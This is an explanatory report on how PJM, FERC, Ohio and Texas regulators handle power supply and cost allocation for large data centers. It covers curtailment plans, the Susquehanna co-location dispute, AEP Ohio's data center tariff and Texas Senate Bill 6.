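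Those cuts would come only in an emergency. Under PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), operators would first run the available plants, use the reductions that customers sell in the energy market and cancel some low-priority trades with neighboring grids. If reserves were still too low, they would tell utilities to reduce the demand of new large loads that lacked matching supply. They would then call on customers already paid to cut their use when supply is short. Involuntary outages for ordinary customers would be the last step. A data center with backup generators could switch to them and keep working. Christopher Pilong, PJM's senior director of operations planning, told FERC that the plan would not mean routine curtailment.

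PJM also offered to pay data centers for the power they gave up, at no more than half the rate it charges plants that fail to perform. Starting with the 2029/30 auction, it wanted to exclude uncovered new large loads from the demand it buys for, so that they would not raise the price for everyone else.

PJM also proposed a registry of all large loads in its region, listing their location, size, starting date, backup generation and any new supply they had secured. State regulators, utilities, the market monitor and FERC could consult it under confidentiality rules. The registry could help planners notice when two utilities had counted the same project, but it would rely on what the utilities reported and would not cover requests outside PJM.

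### FERC stops both proposals

FERC ruled on the purchase on September 29, the day before PJM planned to start taking offers. It accepted the proposal but suspended it for five months, the longest delay that section 205 allows. According to Duwve (2026), an energy lawyer, FERC ordered a hearing on written evidence about the plan's division of costs, the terms on which transmission owners could leave the arrangement, and the collateral that electricity suppliers must post. FERC encouraged PJM to skip the hearing and file a better proposal.

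After the suspension, PJM postponed the purchase, which it had meant to finish before its December capacity auction. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). FERC's main concern was how to divide the costs. The Department of Energy backed FERC in a rare filing and said in a press release that large electricity users should pay for the new generation and infrastructure they need.

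On October 9, FERC rejected most of the curtailment plan, including the interim service and the rules for bringing new supply, but kept two small pieces, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026). FERC mainly objected that the plan intruded on state authority. The commissioners wrote that the Federal Power Act "leaves to the states alone" all non-wholesale sales, most notably retail sales, according to a report in The Hill excerpted in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). The wording follows the Supreme Court's opinion in *EPSA*.

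FERC also found that the plan appeared discriminatory, Howland reported. The Federal Power Act forbids undue discrimination, or treating similar customers differently without a good reason. The plan's starting date left it open to this objection. If two identical data centers opened in May and July 2027, PJM could curtail only the July one early in an emergency. The older data center would use just as much of the scarce power, though PJM could answer that the newer one makes an existing shortage worse.

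### Is the order of power cuts a retail matter?

PJM had tried to leave retail decisions to the states. Under its plan, it would set the size of the cut in each utility's zone, and states and local utilities would decide how to apply it to individual customers, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*. PJM can already order utilities to cut off customers at the last stage of an emergency, regardless of who caused the shortage. Its best argument is that the new plan only changed the order of the cuts, so that households would not lose power to keep a new data center running.

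However, a customer's place in that order is a large part of the service it buys. Under PJM's plan, a federal tariff would have given some retail customers less reliable service than others, even if they paid the same rate. The states could choose among the data centers in a zone, but PJM had already defined which ones could face early cuts. FERC had rejected Tri-State's tariff for a similar reason. The payments for reduced demand that the Supreme Court upheld in *EPSA* differed because customers chose whether to take part and states could keep their customers out.

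FERC has the stronger legal argument, since Congress gave it no general power to set retail terms to prevent a shortage. It also had other ways to reduce the problem. Suppliers buy capacity at wholesale, so FERC can require a fairer division of that cost and leave each state to pass it on. Grid operators can offer faster connections to data centers that volunteer for power cuts, as New England's operator proposed in November.

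Some companies will also bring supply without any mandate. Gayed (2026), in *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*, pointed to a deal between Google and the power company Constellation, announced three days before the October order, that would add 890 megawatts of nuclear capacity. That is only about 13 percent of the shortfall in the July auction, and PJM would still have to decide whom to cut first if too little supply arrives.

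### Why the states could not easily do it themselves

Every state commission in PJM could write a similar rule into its own retail tariffs, and FERC's order does not prevent this. In the January statement, 13 governors of both parties had agreed on a goal. At a FERC conference in July, commissioners had stressed that states would have to act on the priorities for cutting power to large loads, retail rates, and permits.

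A state that adopted its own rule would share the benefits with the rest of the region but bear the drawbacks alone. If Ohio made new data centers accept power cuts first, every state in PJM would gain from the power those data centers released, but only Ohio would become less attractive to developers. A developer could avoid the rule by building in Pennsylvania and drawing on the same power plants, so Ohio's households would still face much of the risk. New Jersey's commission raised this problem when it supported the market monitor.

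PJM's plan would have removed that incentive within its region by applying one rule throughout, but it would also have given developers a new reason to consider Georgia or Texas. The plan never took effect, so the case offers no evidence that any developer moved because of it. The case does show that developers can benefit from divided authority without jurisdiction shopping. A data center that stayed where it was could still connect without new supply, because no authority had the power to refuse it for that reason.

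One proposal for getting the states to act together would give them a share of PJM's "filing rights", the rights to propose tariff changes under section 205. Kelliher (2026), a former FERC chairman, argues in *States cannot be granted filing rights under Section 205* that FERC should reject the idea. Peskoe (2026), in *FERC has options for modernizing PJM's governance*, argues that FERC's authority over transmission governance allows it to change who holds these rights. Even if Peskoe is correct, the change would not solve the curtailment plan's jurisdictional problem, because a rule that the states proposed through PJM would still be part of a federal tariff, and the states cannot enlarge FERC's jurisdiction by agreeing to it. The states could use their filing rights to shape wholesale rules and then adopt matching retail rules at home.

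In an emergency, the federal government can act across state lines under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary issue temporary orders to keep the grid running. During a cold spell in January 2026, Wright authorized PJM to tell data centers, factories and other large sites to start their backup generators, as Bloomberg's *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households* (2026) reported. The department issued a similar order on September 1, the day PJM applied for it, according to DOE's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). PJM could use backup generators only as a last resort, at or just before the most serious level of grid emergency.

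Such orders can free up power for households within hours. But they do not make data centers bring new supply, and a developer cannot know in advance what an order will require. Under PJM's plan, developers would have known the terms before they built.

### The purchase shrinks

PJM revised its planned purchase in response to the September order. The consulting firm ICF says the new version reduces the risks for utilities. Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, reported on November 3 that PJM might buy as little as 630 megawatts, down from about 6,800. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies attributed the change to utilities lowering their forecasts of demand from large loads.

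A drop of about 90 percent in three months casts doubt on the original figure. Some of the demand may have come from speculative projects or duplicate requests that developers had since dropped. Utilities may also have become more cautious once a high forecast could leave them paying for power plants nobody needed. That caution could correct an exaggerated forecast, but it could also lead utilities to leave out real projects. If those data centers open anyway, PJM will have bought about a tenth of the supply it originally sought, and it will lack the rule that would have let it cut off their power before other customers'.

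Better tracking would reduce this uncertainty. In its filing, the Department of Energy urged PJM to track whether each project opens, shrinks, is delayed or is dropped, so that the cost of new plants falls on the customers responsible for them (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

In early November, Exelon, which owns several utilities in PJM, asked FERC for a larger change (Howland, 2026, *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes*). It wants FERC to order a "prompt" auction, in which PJM would buy capacity shortly before it needed it. By then, many of the data centers in the forecast would be open or nearly finished, so PJM would know much better how much to buy. But a high price would come too late for anyone to build a new plant for that year.

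## Amazon and the Susquehanna nuclear plant

PJM's rejected curtailment plan would have rewarded developers for bringing new power plants, but some had already tried buying power from existing plants and connecting to them directly. The first large test was at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, which has two reactors and a capacity of 2,520 megawatts. Its majority owner, Talen Energy, planned a data center campus nearby. In March 2024, Talen said it had agreed to sell the campus to Amazon's cloud computing business for $650 million, Utility Dive reported. Amazon would buy power from the plant in steps of 120 megawatts, up to 960, with a one-time option to stop at 480.

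### What changes on the plant's side of the meter

Normally, a power plant feeds the grid through one metered connection, and a data center draws from the grid through another, perhaps hundreds of miles away. A co-located data center connects directly to the plant's equipment, on the plant's side of the meter. The power it uses never crosses that meter, so the grid receives less from the plant and delivers nothing to the data center.

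This arrangement can change what the customer owes. A large customer on PJM's grid usually relies on network service, which gives it the right to draw power at any time. Its supplier pays a transmission charge based on the customer's demand when the local zone reaches its yearly peak. The bill also includes the utility's distribution charge, surcharges and taxes. Talen's subsidiary, Susquehanna Nuclear, argued that a data center behind the plant's meter was not on the network, had no right to grid service and so did not owe these charges. It would still pay Talen for the power. Two other plant owners, Constellation and Vistra, argued that state law alone governed the sale because the power neither came from nor entered the interstate grid. FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024) describes these arguments and the replies to them.

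A data center co-located with a nuclear plant is not fully separate from the grid. The plant's federal license requires it to stay connected. The data center's demand varies, and reactors do not usually adjust their output to follow it, so other plants on the grid have to. The grid also provides "black start", the power needed to restart plants after a blackout. PJM told Maryland regulators in September 2024 that co-located data centers benefit from such services whenever they are consuming power. Constellation replied that if anyone used these services, it was the power plant, and that FERC had chosen not to charge plants for them.

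The separation failed in November 2023, when a Susquehanna reactor went offline and the data center drew power from the grid for several hours. Talen's subsidiary paid for the service and installed more equipment, including a breaker to cut off the data center if its reactor stopped.

### The request for 480 megawatts

PJM, Talen's subsidiary and PPL Electric Utilities, which owns the local lines, had already agreed that the plant could serve up to 150 megawatts of data centers behind each reactor. FERC's staff approved the agreement in March 2023, and nobody objected. In June 2024, PJM asked FERC under section 205 to approve an amended agreement that raised the total from 300 megawatts to 480.

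PJM had found that the plant could divert 480 megawatts without a material effect on the grid, but anything more would require upgrades. This weakened the claim that the campus had nothing to do with the grid. Engineers had designed the surrounding lines to carry the plant's output, and diverting enough of it changes how power flows across the region.

The amendment also stated that the campus was "not Network Load". PJM called this a statement of fact, since no supplier had signed the campus up for network service. Exelon and American Electric Power (AEP), which own utilities elsewhere in PJM, objected that the wording created a new kind of customer. The campus would take neither of the two types of transmission service in PJM's tariff, which were network service and point-to-point service, which reserves capacity between two places on the grid. The two companies asked FERC to hold a hearing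 or reject the amendment.

### What the $140 million measured

Exelon and AEP estimated that the arrangement could shift $58 million to $140 million a year in costs onto other customers (Good, 2024).

The higher figure, $140 million a year, comes to about $292,000 for each of the 480 megawatts, or about $34 per megawatt-hour used. The lower one comes to about $121,000 per megawatt. Exelon and AEP's experts calculated the higher figure by assuming that the campus would average 98 percent of its peak demand and pay one of PPL's retail rates for large customers. They included distribution charges, surcharges and taxes, so the total is not purely a transmission cost, although some press coverage implied that it was. They also priced all 480 megawatts, although FERC's staff had already approved 300. At the same rate, the additional 180 megawatts would account for $52.5 million.

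The estimate also assumes that Amazon would otherwise have built the same campus on PPL's system and paid the full rate. Talen's subsidiary said the $140 million was simply what PPL would have earned from such a customer. PPL had built nothing for the campus, so it had no costs to pass on. PPL, whose customers would supposedly have paid, also thought the estimate was too high.

Talen had the better argument about the amount. Transmission owners recover a yearly sum from customers, divided according to demand. If the campus joined the grid without needing new lines, everyone else's share would fall. If it co-located, other customers would miss out on that saving, but their bills would not rise. If connecting it to the grid required expensive upgrades, they might be better off with co-location, as Constellation argued.

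Exelon and AEP made a stronger argument when they said that the campus would benefit from a grid that other people paid to maintain. However, as Talen's subsidiary pointed out, they had not calculated what the balancing and restart services were worth.

PJM's market monitor raised a larger objection, warning that if every nuclear plant in the region did the same, energy and capacity prices would rise and fossil fuel plants would run more often to replace the missing supply. Talen's economists replied that a data center has the same effect on the market whether it takes power from the plant or from the grid. This is true if the data center would be the same size and open at the same time either way, but a main attraction of co-location was that the data center could open sooner.

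### FERC's rejection and the deal that replaced it

FERC rejected the amendment on November 1, 2024, by two votes to one, with two commissioners not taking part. PJM has a standard agreement for connecting power plants, and it can depart from that agreement only when something particular to one connection makes the change necessary. PJM had taken several of its proposed terms from its general guidance on co-location, and other plant owners wanted similar deals. FERC concluded that PJM had not shown that these terms were unique to Susquehanna. It did not decide whether the campus used the grid or owed anything for it.

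Willie Phillips, FERC's chairman at the time, dissented. He would have approved the amendment and required regular reports, and he said the rejection put the country's lead in artificial intelligence at risk. Commissioner Mark Christie voted with the majority but said he was open to co-location. He worried that approval would set a precedent before FERC understood the effects on reliability and costs.

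The rejection left the 300-megawatt arrangement in place without the stronger safeguards in the amendment. PPL had supported those safeguards and considered the existing agreement unjust and unreasonable.

Talen's subsidiary challenged FERC in the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, but Talen changed the deal before the court ruled. In June 2025, it announced that it would sell Amazon up to 1,920 megawatts from Susquehanna through 2042. The power would go through the plant's meter and over PPL's lines, a "front-of-the-meter" arrangement that would make Amazon an ordinary grid customer with a contract to buy power from the plant. The existing data center would move to this arrangement too.

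Exelon and another utility company, FirstEnergy, later told FERC that the switch proved the old tariff worked. FERC rejected this argument in its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), saying that one decision to abandon co-location did not make the rules clear and might be evidence that they were unclear.

### Avoiding regulation or saving time

The market monitor argued in 2024 that the main benefit of co-location for the campus was "avoiding state and federal regulation" and the charges that come with it. It also considered the separation from the grid an illusion.

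Talen said co-location could meet new demand "on a timeline that serves the customer quickly", according to World Nuclear News' *Talen opposes objection to Susquehanna data centre plans*. Its subsidiary told FERC that customers who arranged their own supply could avoid long connection delays and expensive grid upgrades. According to Utility Dive, Constellation accused Exelon and AEP of self-interest, because utilities earn a return on the lines they build and lose that business when a data center does not need them.

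Both explanations can be true, since a developer who avoids the utility's service also avoids its queue. The case meets two of the conditions for jurisdiction shopping. First, the difference in rules was worth a lot of money. The utilities estimated that the avoided charges would have equaled the campus's purchase price in under five years. Second, the developer had a workable alternative, because the same campus could take grid service from the same plant, as the developer later agreed to do.

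The third condition, that the difference in rules changed the developer's conduct, is harder to judge. Talen dropped co-location after FERC blocked its expansion, which suggests that the rules mattered. But Amazon then agreed to buy twice as much power as the original maximum, with grid charges included. Savings on those charges may have made co-location attractive, but the project did not depend on them.

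Although a single PJM tariff applied, a developer's prospects also depended partly on which utility owned the nearby lines. PPL signed the agreement with Talen, but Constellation, which wanted similar arrangements at its own plants, complained that Exelon had delayed its requests. Exelon blamed Constellation, saying it had tried to bypass retail service in violation of Illinois law.

### The choices FERC created

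In February 2025, FERC opened a section 206 case on co-location in PJM. On December 18, FERC ruled that PJM's tariff was unreasonable because it lacked clear rules on what a plant serving a co-located data center had to do or what transmission service the data center needed. The plant owner must now name an eligible customer, usually the data center's electricity supplier, to take transmission service for the data center.

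That customer can choose full network service. The transmission charge then covers the data center's total demand, including the part that the neighboring plant supplies, because the grid has to be ready to serve all of it. If the grid needs upgrades first, the customer can take an interim service until the upgrades are finished, but PJM may cut that service.

The other choices suit data centers that can limit their use of the grid. *Firm contract demand* reserves a fixed amount of grid power. *Non-firm contract demand* provides power only when the grid has spare capacity after serving firm customers. FERC told the transmission owners to charge less for it.

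Suppose the 500-megawatt campus sits beside a gas plant and reserves 100 megawatts of firm service. If firm service costs the same per megawatt as network service, the campus's transmission charge falls by four-fifths. In return, it must install controls that keep it from drawing more than it reserved. If it later wants full network service, PJM must study the request, and the campus must wait for any upgrades.

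FERC did not require a minimum reservation. Co-located data centers must pay for frequency regulation, which keeps supply and demand in balance from moment to moment, and for black start, the ability to restart the grid after a blackout. But a data center that reserves no transmission service could pay nothing else toward the grid. The transmission owners proposed a "grid reliance charge" on any demand a data center had not reserved, at 25.8 percent of the normal rate before some adjustments. This would have roughly doubled the transmission bill for the 500-megawatt campus. Vistra called the charge excessive because frequency regulation and black start make up only 0.5 percent of PJM's billings. Constellation proposed a charge based on the cost of the smallest grid that could connect every customer.

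In June 2026, FERC declined to add any such charge for now, because the evidence did not show what the benefits were worth. Commissioner Judy Chang agreed but warned that if many data centers chose that route and paid little or nothing, costs could shift to others. PJM must report each year on who uses the new services and how much they contribute.

FERC also changed the rules for customers that own generators behind their own meters. Previously, a supplier could subtract those generators' output when PJM calculated its transmission charges. If a factory used 80 megawatts at the peak and generated 60, the supplier paid for 20. PJM still had to serve all 80 if the generator failed, but it did not plan for that much. FERC decided this was no longer reasonable for very large customers. It ordered a size limit, a three-year transition and exemptions for some existing contracts.

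PJM proposed basing the limit on the size of the generator. FERC required it to use the size of the customer's load instead, according to Troutman Energy Report. Under PJM's proposal, a huge data center might have qualified by installing a modest generator. FERC also let these customers use the new contract services. It exempted some industrial plants that produce both heat and power if their demand stops whenever their generator does.

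### What the states still decide

FERC left states their usual control over siting and retail costs, and confirmed that a state also decides whether a plant may serve a co-located data center. It again avoided ruling on the physical connection of retail customers.

Constellation worried that states could use their powers to undo the federal choices. It said some utilities had asked state commissions to let them demand financial security based on the full network rate from co-located data centers, even though FERC had approved cheaper services. FERC said the security agreements were outside the case. It confirmed the states' authority over retail costs but said they may not use it to interfere with wholesale rates. A developer may therefore find that a service is available under the federal tariff but expensive to use in a particular state.

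PJM wanted the eligible customer to prove that state regulators had authorized it to serve the data center. FERC considered this proof unnecessary and left enforcement to the states. Exelon and FirstEnergy argued that the contract services intruded on state authority because they involved cutting power to retail customers. FERC disagreed. These services let the customer choose the limits, unlike PJM's curtailment plan, which FERC rejected four months later.

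### Leaving the grid

A plant owner that does not name an eligible customer has to disconnect from PJM and serve the data center as an island, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Directs Co-Location Reforms in PJM* (2025). A nuclear plant cannot do this because of its license. A gas plant can, but it needs spare generators in case one fails, and it cannot sell their unused output to the market. Exelon and FirstEnergy also said it is very difficult to provide frequency regulation and black start on an isolated system.

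A supplier that state law treats as a utility could also have to serve other customers, or could conflict with the local utility's exclusive territory. New Hampshire's exemption for off-grid suppliers removes that problem, but a supplier would lose the exemption if it added a line to the grid for backup.

The proposed DATA Act would be of limited help to a developer because FERC already has little authority over an isolated system within one state. A federal exemption would provide legal certainty but would not by itself change the supplier's status under state law.

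Few large AI sites appear to operate entirely off-grid, though nobody has a reliable count. In 2026, PJM's transmission owners told FERC that they knew of no existing or proposed co-located data center that was choosing to operate off-grid. They had an interest in saying so, because it supported their case for the grid reliance charge, and they might not know about a developer that never asked them for a connection. The Energy Information Administration's annual survey of power plants covers only generators connected to the grid, so it would miss off-grid sites too. A site with its own generators may also use the grid. For example, xAI installed gas turbines at its Memphis data center but also took power from the local utility.

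In PJM, FERC closed the gap that Talen had tried to use, so a co-located data center can no longer stay connected unless someone takes responsibility for its transmission service. FERC's June 2026 orders asked the other grid operators to address co-location, but those operators' rules are still unsettled. A data center in PJM can still pay very little by reserving little or no grid service. For most developers this is probably a better deal than leaving the grid, since it keeps the plant connected and lets the data center apply for more grid power later. Unlike Talen's arrangement, this option will appear in PJM's annual reports, so FERC can add a minimum charge if many data centers choose it.

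## Ohio and Texas: two states set different terms for large customers

Most data centers have their own meter and buy power as ordinary retail customers, so the state decides what a developer must promise before a utility builds lines for it. In Ohio, the state commission approved strict terms for data centers served by one utility, and the utility's requests on file shrank by four-fifths. The Texas legislature passed a law that covers most of the state, and requests there kept growing while officials wrote the detailed rules.

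### What a large-load tariff asks for

A utility may have to build substations and high-voltage lines years before a new campus uses any power. It recovers the money slowly, largely through demand charges, which are based on a customer's highest use in the month rather than its total energy use. If the campus opens at half the planned size, its demand charges halve too, and other customers pay the difference.

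A large-load tariff moves that risk onto the developer through four contract terms. A minimum bill makes the customer pay for a set share of the capacity it reserved, even if it uses less. The contract also sets how many years the customer must pay. Collateral, such as cash or a bank's letter of credit, protects the utility if the customer goes bankrupt. A customer that leaves early owes an exit fee. These terms depend on one another, because a minimum bill is worth little if the customer can cancel after a year or is a shell company with no assets.

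### AEP Ohio's terms

AEP Ohio, the American Electric Power utility that serves the Columbus area, stopped taking new data center requests in central Ohio in March 2023. Central Ohio has no power plants under PJM's control, so its electricity arrives over long high-voltage lines. Peak demand there was about 4,000 megawatts, and customers with signed contracts were due to add 4,400 more by 2030. The company's planners found that the network could not reliably carry more than that. Over 50 other customers, with about 90 sites, wanted more than 30,000 megawatts.

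In May 2024, AEP Ohio asked the state commission for a special data center tariff, and two groups offered rival settlements. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several industry groups wanted terms that applied to every customer above 50 megawatts, but only where AEP Ohio could prove that its lines were short of capacity. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart wanted terms for data centers alone. The commission chose the second settlement on July 9, 2025, in an order that Walmart (2025) later filed as an exhibit in a Florida rate case.

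The tariff covers any data center that adds more than 25 megawatts. AEP Ohio counts facilities on one site together, so a developer cannot avoid the tariff by splitting a campus into 20-megawatt buildings. A developer must first own the land, lease it or hold an option to buy it, and pay a study fee of $10,000 to $100,000. AEP Ohio then works out how to serve the site and offers contracts, which the developer has 60 days to sign. A developer that signs but cancels before the connection date must repay everything AEP Ohio spent on building for it.

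The contract covers a ramp-up period of up to four years and the eight years after it. During the ramp-up, the customer must reserve at least 50 percent of its final capacity in the first year, then 65, 80 and 90 percent in the following years. A customer without a strong credit rating must provide a parent company's guarantee or post collateral equal to half of its minimum charges under the contract. The commission relaxed this requirement to keep Ohio attractive to investors, allowing a financial sponsor to meet it by co-signing.

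A customer that reserves more than 75 megawatts must pay for at least 57.5 megawatts plus everything it reserved above 75, up to 85 percent of the reservation. If a data center reserves 100 megawatts but its use peaks at 50 after the ramp-up, it must pay demand charges on 57.5 + 25 = 82.5 megawatts. It pays for 32.5 megawatts it doesn't use, which raises the demand charge per megawatt used to 1.65 times the normal rate. At an illustrative $10 per kilowatt per month, the unused capacity would cost $325,000 a month, or about $31 million over the eight years after the ramp-up.

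Under the old tariff, the same customer would have paid for 60 megawatts, based on the minimum AEP reported to PJM, or 65, based on the one the law firm Vorys gives. The customer could also lower its minimum by transferring up to a quarter of its reservation to another data center. If it transferred the full quarter, it would have 75 megawatts left and a minimum of 57.5. It is not allowed to profit from the transfer, because the commission worried about an illegal secondary market in grid capacity.

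A customer can leave its contract early, but no sooner than five years after the ramp-up ends, when three years remain. The exit fee is at least three years of minimum charges, so a customer that leaves at the first opportunity pays about as much as one that stays to the end.

The commission rejected the claim that the tariff was onerous, noting that a data center that forecasts its demand accurately pays the same rates as any other large customer. The technology companies also called the tariff discriminatory, because a factory of the same size would need the same lines. They pointed out that AEP's own utilities in Indiana and West Virginia had agreed to terms that covered all very large customers. The commission replied that data centers run near full capacity day and night and share risks across the whole industry. If chips become much more efficient or the market declines, many data centers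 could cut their demand at once, whereas a mixture of factories is unlikely to do so. That shared risk is a good reason to treat a large group of data centers differently, though a single factory that never opened would leave a line unused just as a single data center would.

The tariff does less for customers outside AEP Ohio's retail business. AEP Ohio must propose ways to return any exit fees to its retail customers. Buckeye Power, the cooperative that later complained to FERC about transmission costs, and AMP, another wholesale power supplier, wanted the money to reduce the transmission rates they pay too. They conceded that the commission might lack authority to order this.

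### Where the requests went

AEP Ohio reported the tariff's results to the commission on February 12, 2026, in a letter covered in New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. Before the tariff, developers had asked for more than 30 gigawatts. When they had to pay for a study, the requests fell to 13.0 gigawatts at 36 sites. They eventually signed contracts for 5.6 gigawatts.

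The drop is steeper when both figures cover the same area. The 30 gigawatts were all in central Ohio, while the later figures cover AEP Ohio's whole territory. In central Ohio alone, developers paid for studies of 9.8 gigawatts and signed contracts for 4.8. The tariff also did not change 12.2 gigawatts of data center contracts that AEP Ohio had signed earlier, more than twice what it has signed since.

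AEP Ohio says the tariff removed speculators. Zach Miller, who handles data centers and economic development for the company, called them "tire kickers" in E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*. The size of the first drop supports him. A study cost at most $100,000, and an option on the land was enough to qualify. Few developers would abandon a serious billion-dollar project over that sum, so most of the 17 gigawatts that disappeared at this stage would probably never have been used in Ohio. However, some developers may have read the contract terms in advance and decided a study was pointless.

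The further drop from 13.0 to 5.6 gigawatts is harder to interpret. These developers controlled land and had paid a fee, and they dropped out when they saw the utility's service plans and the financial commitments. Either the 12-year contract or the wait for power may have deterred them. AEP (2025) told PJM in September 2025 that it expected the new loads to begin in 2031. A company that needed power in 2028 would have dropped out regardless of the minimum bill.

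The Ohio Manufacturers' Association predicted in *PUCO Approves Data Center Tariff, Opens Door to Discriminatory Tariffs* (2025) that the commission's decision would discourage business investment. By February 2026, it was arguing that even AEP Ohio's reduced figure of 13 gigawatts overstated demand by at least 3.3 gigawatts, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. These arguments fit together awkwardly, because if so many of the requests were speculative, Ohio lost little when they disappeared. Within days, a letter from AEP Ohio showed that the manufacturers had underestimated the excess, since developers had signed for 7.4 gigawatts less than they had paid to study. The tariff dispute has since moved to the Ohio Supreme Court, according to WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court*.

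The other explanation is that real projects went to other utilities or states. AEP Ohio's totals cannot settle this because they do not show what became of the developers that left. Proving it would require a named campus that left AEP Ohio's queue after July 2025 and soon afterwards filed or broke ground somewhere else. So far the public record of the tariff shows no such case.

The two explanations also overlap. Suppose a company asked for power in Columbus, Indianapolis and Dallas, meaning to build only one campus, and chose Dallas. Its Ohio request was speculative, and its real project went to Texas. If it preferred Dallas from the start, the Ohio tariff made it reveal that it would not build there but did not drive the project away.

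### The cost of asking four times

Developers file duplicate requests because each one improves their chance of getting power in time. Suppose the developer of the 500-megawatt campus believes each utility has a 30 percent chance of meeting the campus's deadline. If it files separate requests with four utilities, the chance that at least one meets the deadline is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent. If requests are free, the developer has no reason to stop at four.

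The cost of a duplicate depends on each utility's requirements. The table assumes that all four utilities use the same terms and that the developer builds at one site and drops the other three.

| What each utility requires | Cost of one request | Cost of four | Loss on the three it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| An information form | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| A $100,000 study fee, the top of AEP Ohio's range | $100,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 |
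| Security of $50,000 per megawatt, as in the Texas Batch Zero process | $25 million | $100 million | Up to $75 million |
| A signed contract on AEP Ohio's terms | Minimum bills on 425 megawatts | Minimum bills on 1,700 megawatts | Repayment of building costs, or years of minimum bills on 1,275 megawatts |

Only the larger sums are likely to deter a developer from making extra requests. Security of $25 million does so if the utility keeps it when the developer withdraws. The fourth request raises the chance of timely power from about 66 to 76 percent, so a developer that expects to lose the full $25 million gains from making it only if timely power is worth more than about $240 million to it. If the utility returns the money, the only cost is the interest. A signed contract is the strongest deterrent, which may be why so much of the demand in Ohio disappeared when developers had to sign.

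Duplicate requests distort forecasts because each utility that receives one may plan for the whole campus. In September 2025, AEP counted 85 percent of the 13.0 gigawatts of studied requests, the share that customers would have to pay for, and put the resulting 11.1 gigawatts in its forecast for PJM. That discount allows for customers that use less than they reserved, but not for customers that never come. If four utilities in PJM each counted 85 percent of our developer's campus, they would report 1,700 megawatts for a project that can use at most 500. PJM would then plan power lines and buy generating capacity for the extra 1,200 megawatts.

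AEP had earlier narrowed a queue of about 35 gigawatts by counting only customers that controlled their land and were ready to sign. Requiring land control screens out developers with no site, but a serious developer can buy options on four sites. The disclosure duty that FERC suggested to PJM would address duplicate requests directly, but only within PJM.

### Texas writes a law for its own grid

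The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state. Because that grid lies largely outside FERC's authority, the legislature could deal with large loads in a single law, Senate Bill 6, and leave many of the details to ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission of Texas. The law took effect on June 20, 2025, and covers customers with a peak demand of 75 megawatts or more, though the commission may lower that threshold, according to the law firm Balch & Bingham (2025).

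Texas Senate Bill 6 requires large customers to help pay the utility's costs of connecting them and to pay a fee of at least $100,000 for the initial study. Under the rule that the state's utility commission proposed to carry out the law, a developer would have to show before a study began that it controlled the site, by deed, purchase option or a lease lasting at least five years past the date it reaches full demand, according to Mondaq's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*. It would also have to disclose any "substantially similar" request, by itself or an affiliate, that could lead it to withdraw this one, change it materially or delay it by a year or more, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*.

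That definition covers requests outside Texas if they could affect the Texas project, so in principle a developer would have to disclose its Ohio filing. The commission would still depend on the developer's honesty, because neither ERCOT nor a Texas utility can see Ohio's queue.

The Texas law also requires large loads to share in power cuts during a shortage, to protect households from outages. Under the proposed rule, customers would have to report any backup generators that could supply at least half of their demand. In an emergency, ERCOT could tell them to switch to those generators or cut their use. ERCOT must also offer a service in which customers of at least 75 megawatts agree to reduce demand with at least 24 hours' notice, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*.

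Texas did not face the conflict with state authority that led FERC to reject PJM's curtailment plan. Its legislature controls the whole grid and adopted compulsory cuts without waiting for federal approval, which suggests that the obstacle in PJM was the division of authority.

### Batch Zero and the governor's pause

ERCOT's list of large-load requests grew from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to about 226 by November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. In June 2026 it was more than 438 gigawatts, almost 90 percent of it for data centers (Walton 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). That is more than five times the highest demand ERCOT has ever served, 85.5 gigawatts.

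Very little of this was close to using power. Developers of 321 of the 445.8 gigawatts on the list in April had not submitted any study to ERCOT, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. ERCOT was reviewing another 93.7, and 22 had met its study requirements. Only 5.9 gigawatts were drawing power, and 3.2 more were approved to start. One reason is that joining the list required only an information form, as ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* reported. The list roughly doubled between November 2025 and April 2026, well after Senate Bill 6 became law, so the law alone did little to discourage new filings.

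ERCOT switched from studying requests one at a time to studying them in groups, the first of which it called Batch Zero. Projects could enter if they had already completed certain studies or if ERCOT's regional planners had included them in an approved plan (ERCOT, *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users*, 2026). ERCOT's board adopted the process on June 2, and the commission approved it on June 18. Developers had to post the security of $50,000 per megawatt by mid-July. The analytics firm Enverus expected 55 projects with 21.7 gigawatts of demand to get in, which is about 5 percent of the queue. CenterPoint, the utility that serves Houston, thought that about 14 gigawatts in its own area would probably be eligible (Walton, *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*, 2026).

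The process also offers two quicker routes. ERCOT will connect some customers sooner if they let it cut their power when local lines are full, and a customer can build its own plant to reduce what it needs from the grid. A site with no grid connection generally falls outside the process, though it may still have to register with the commission, according to ERCOT.

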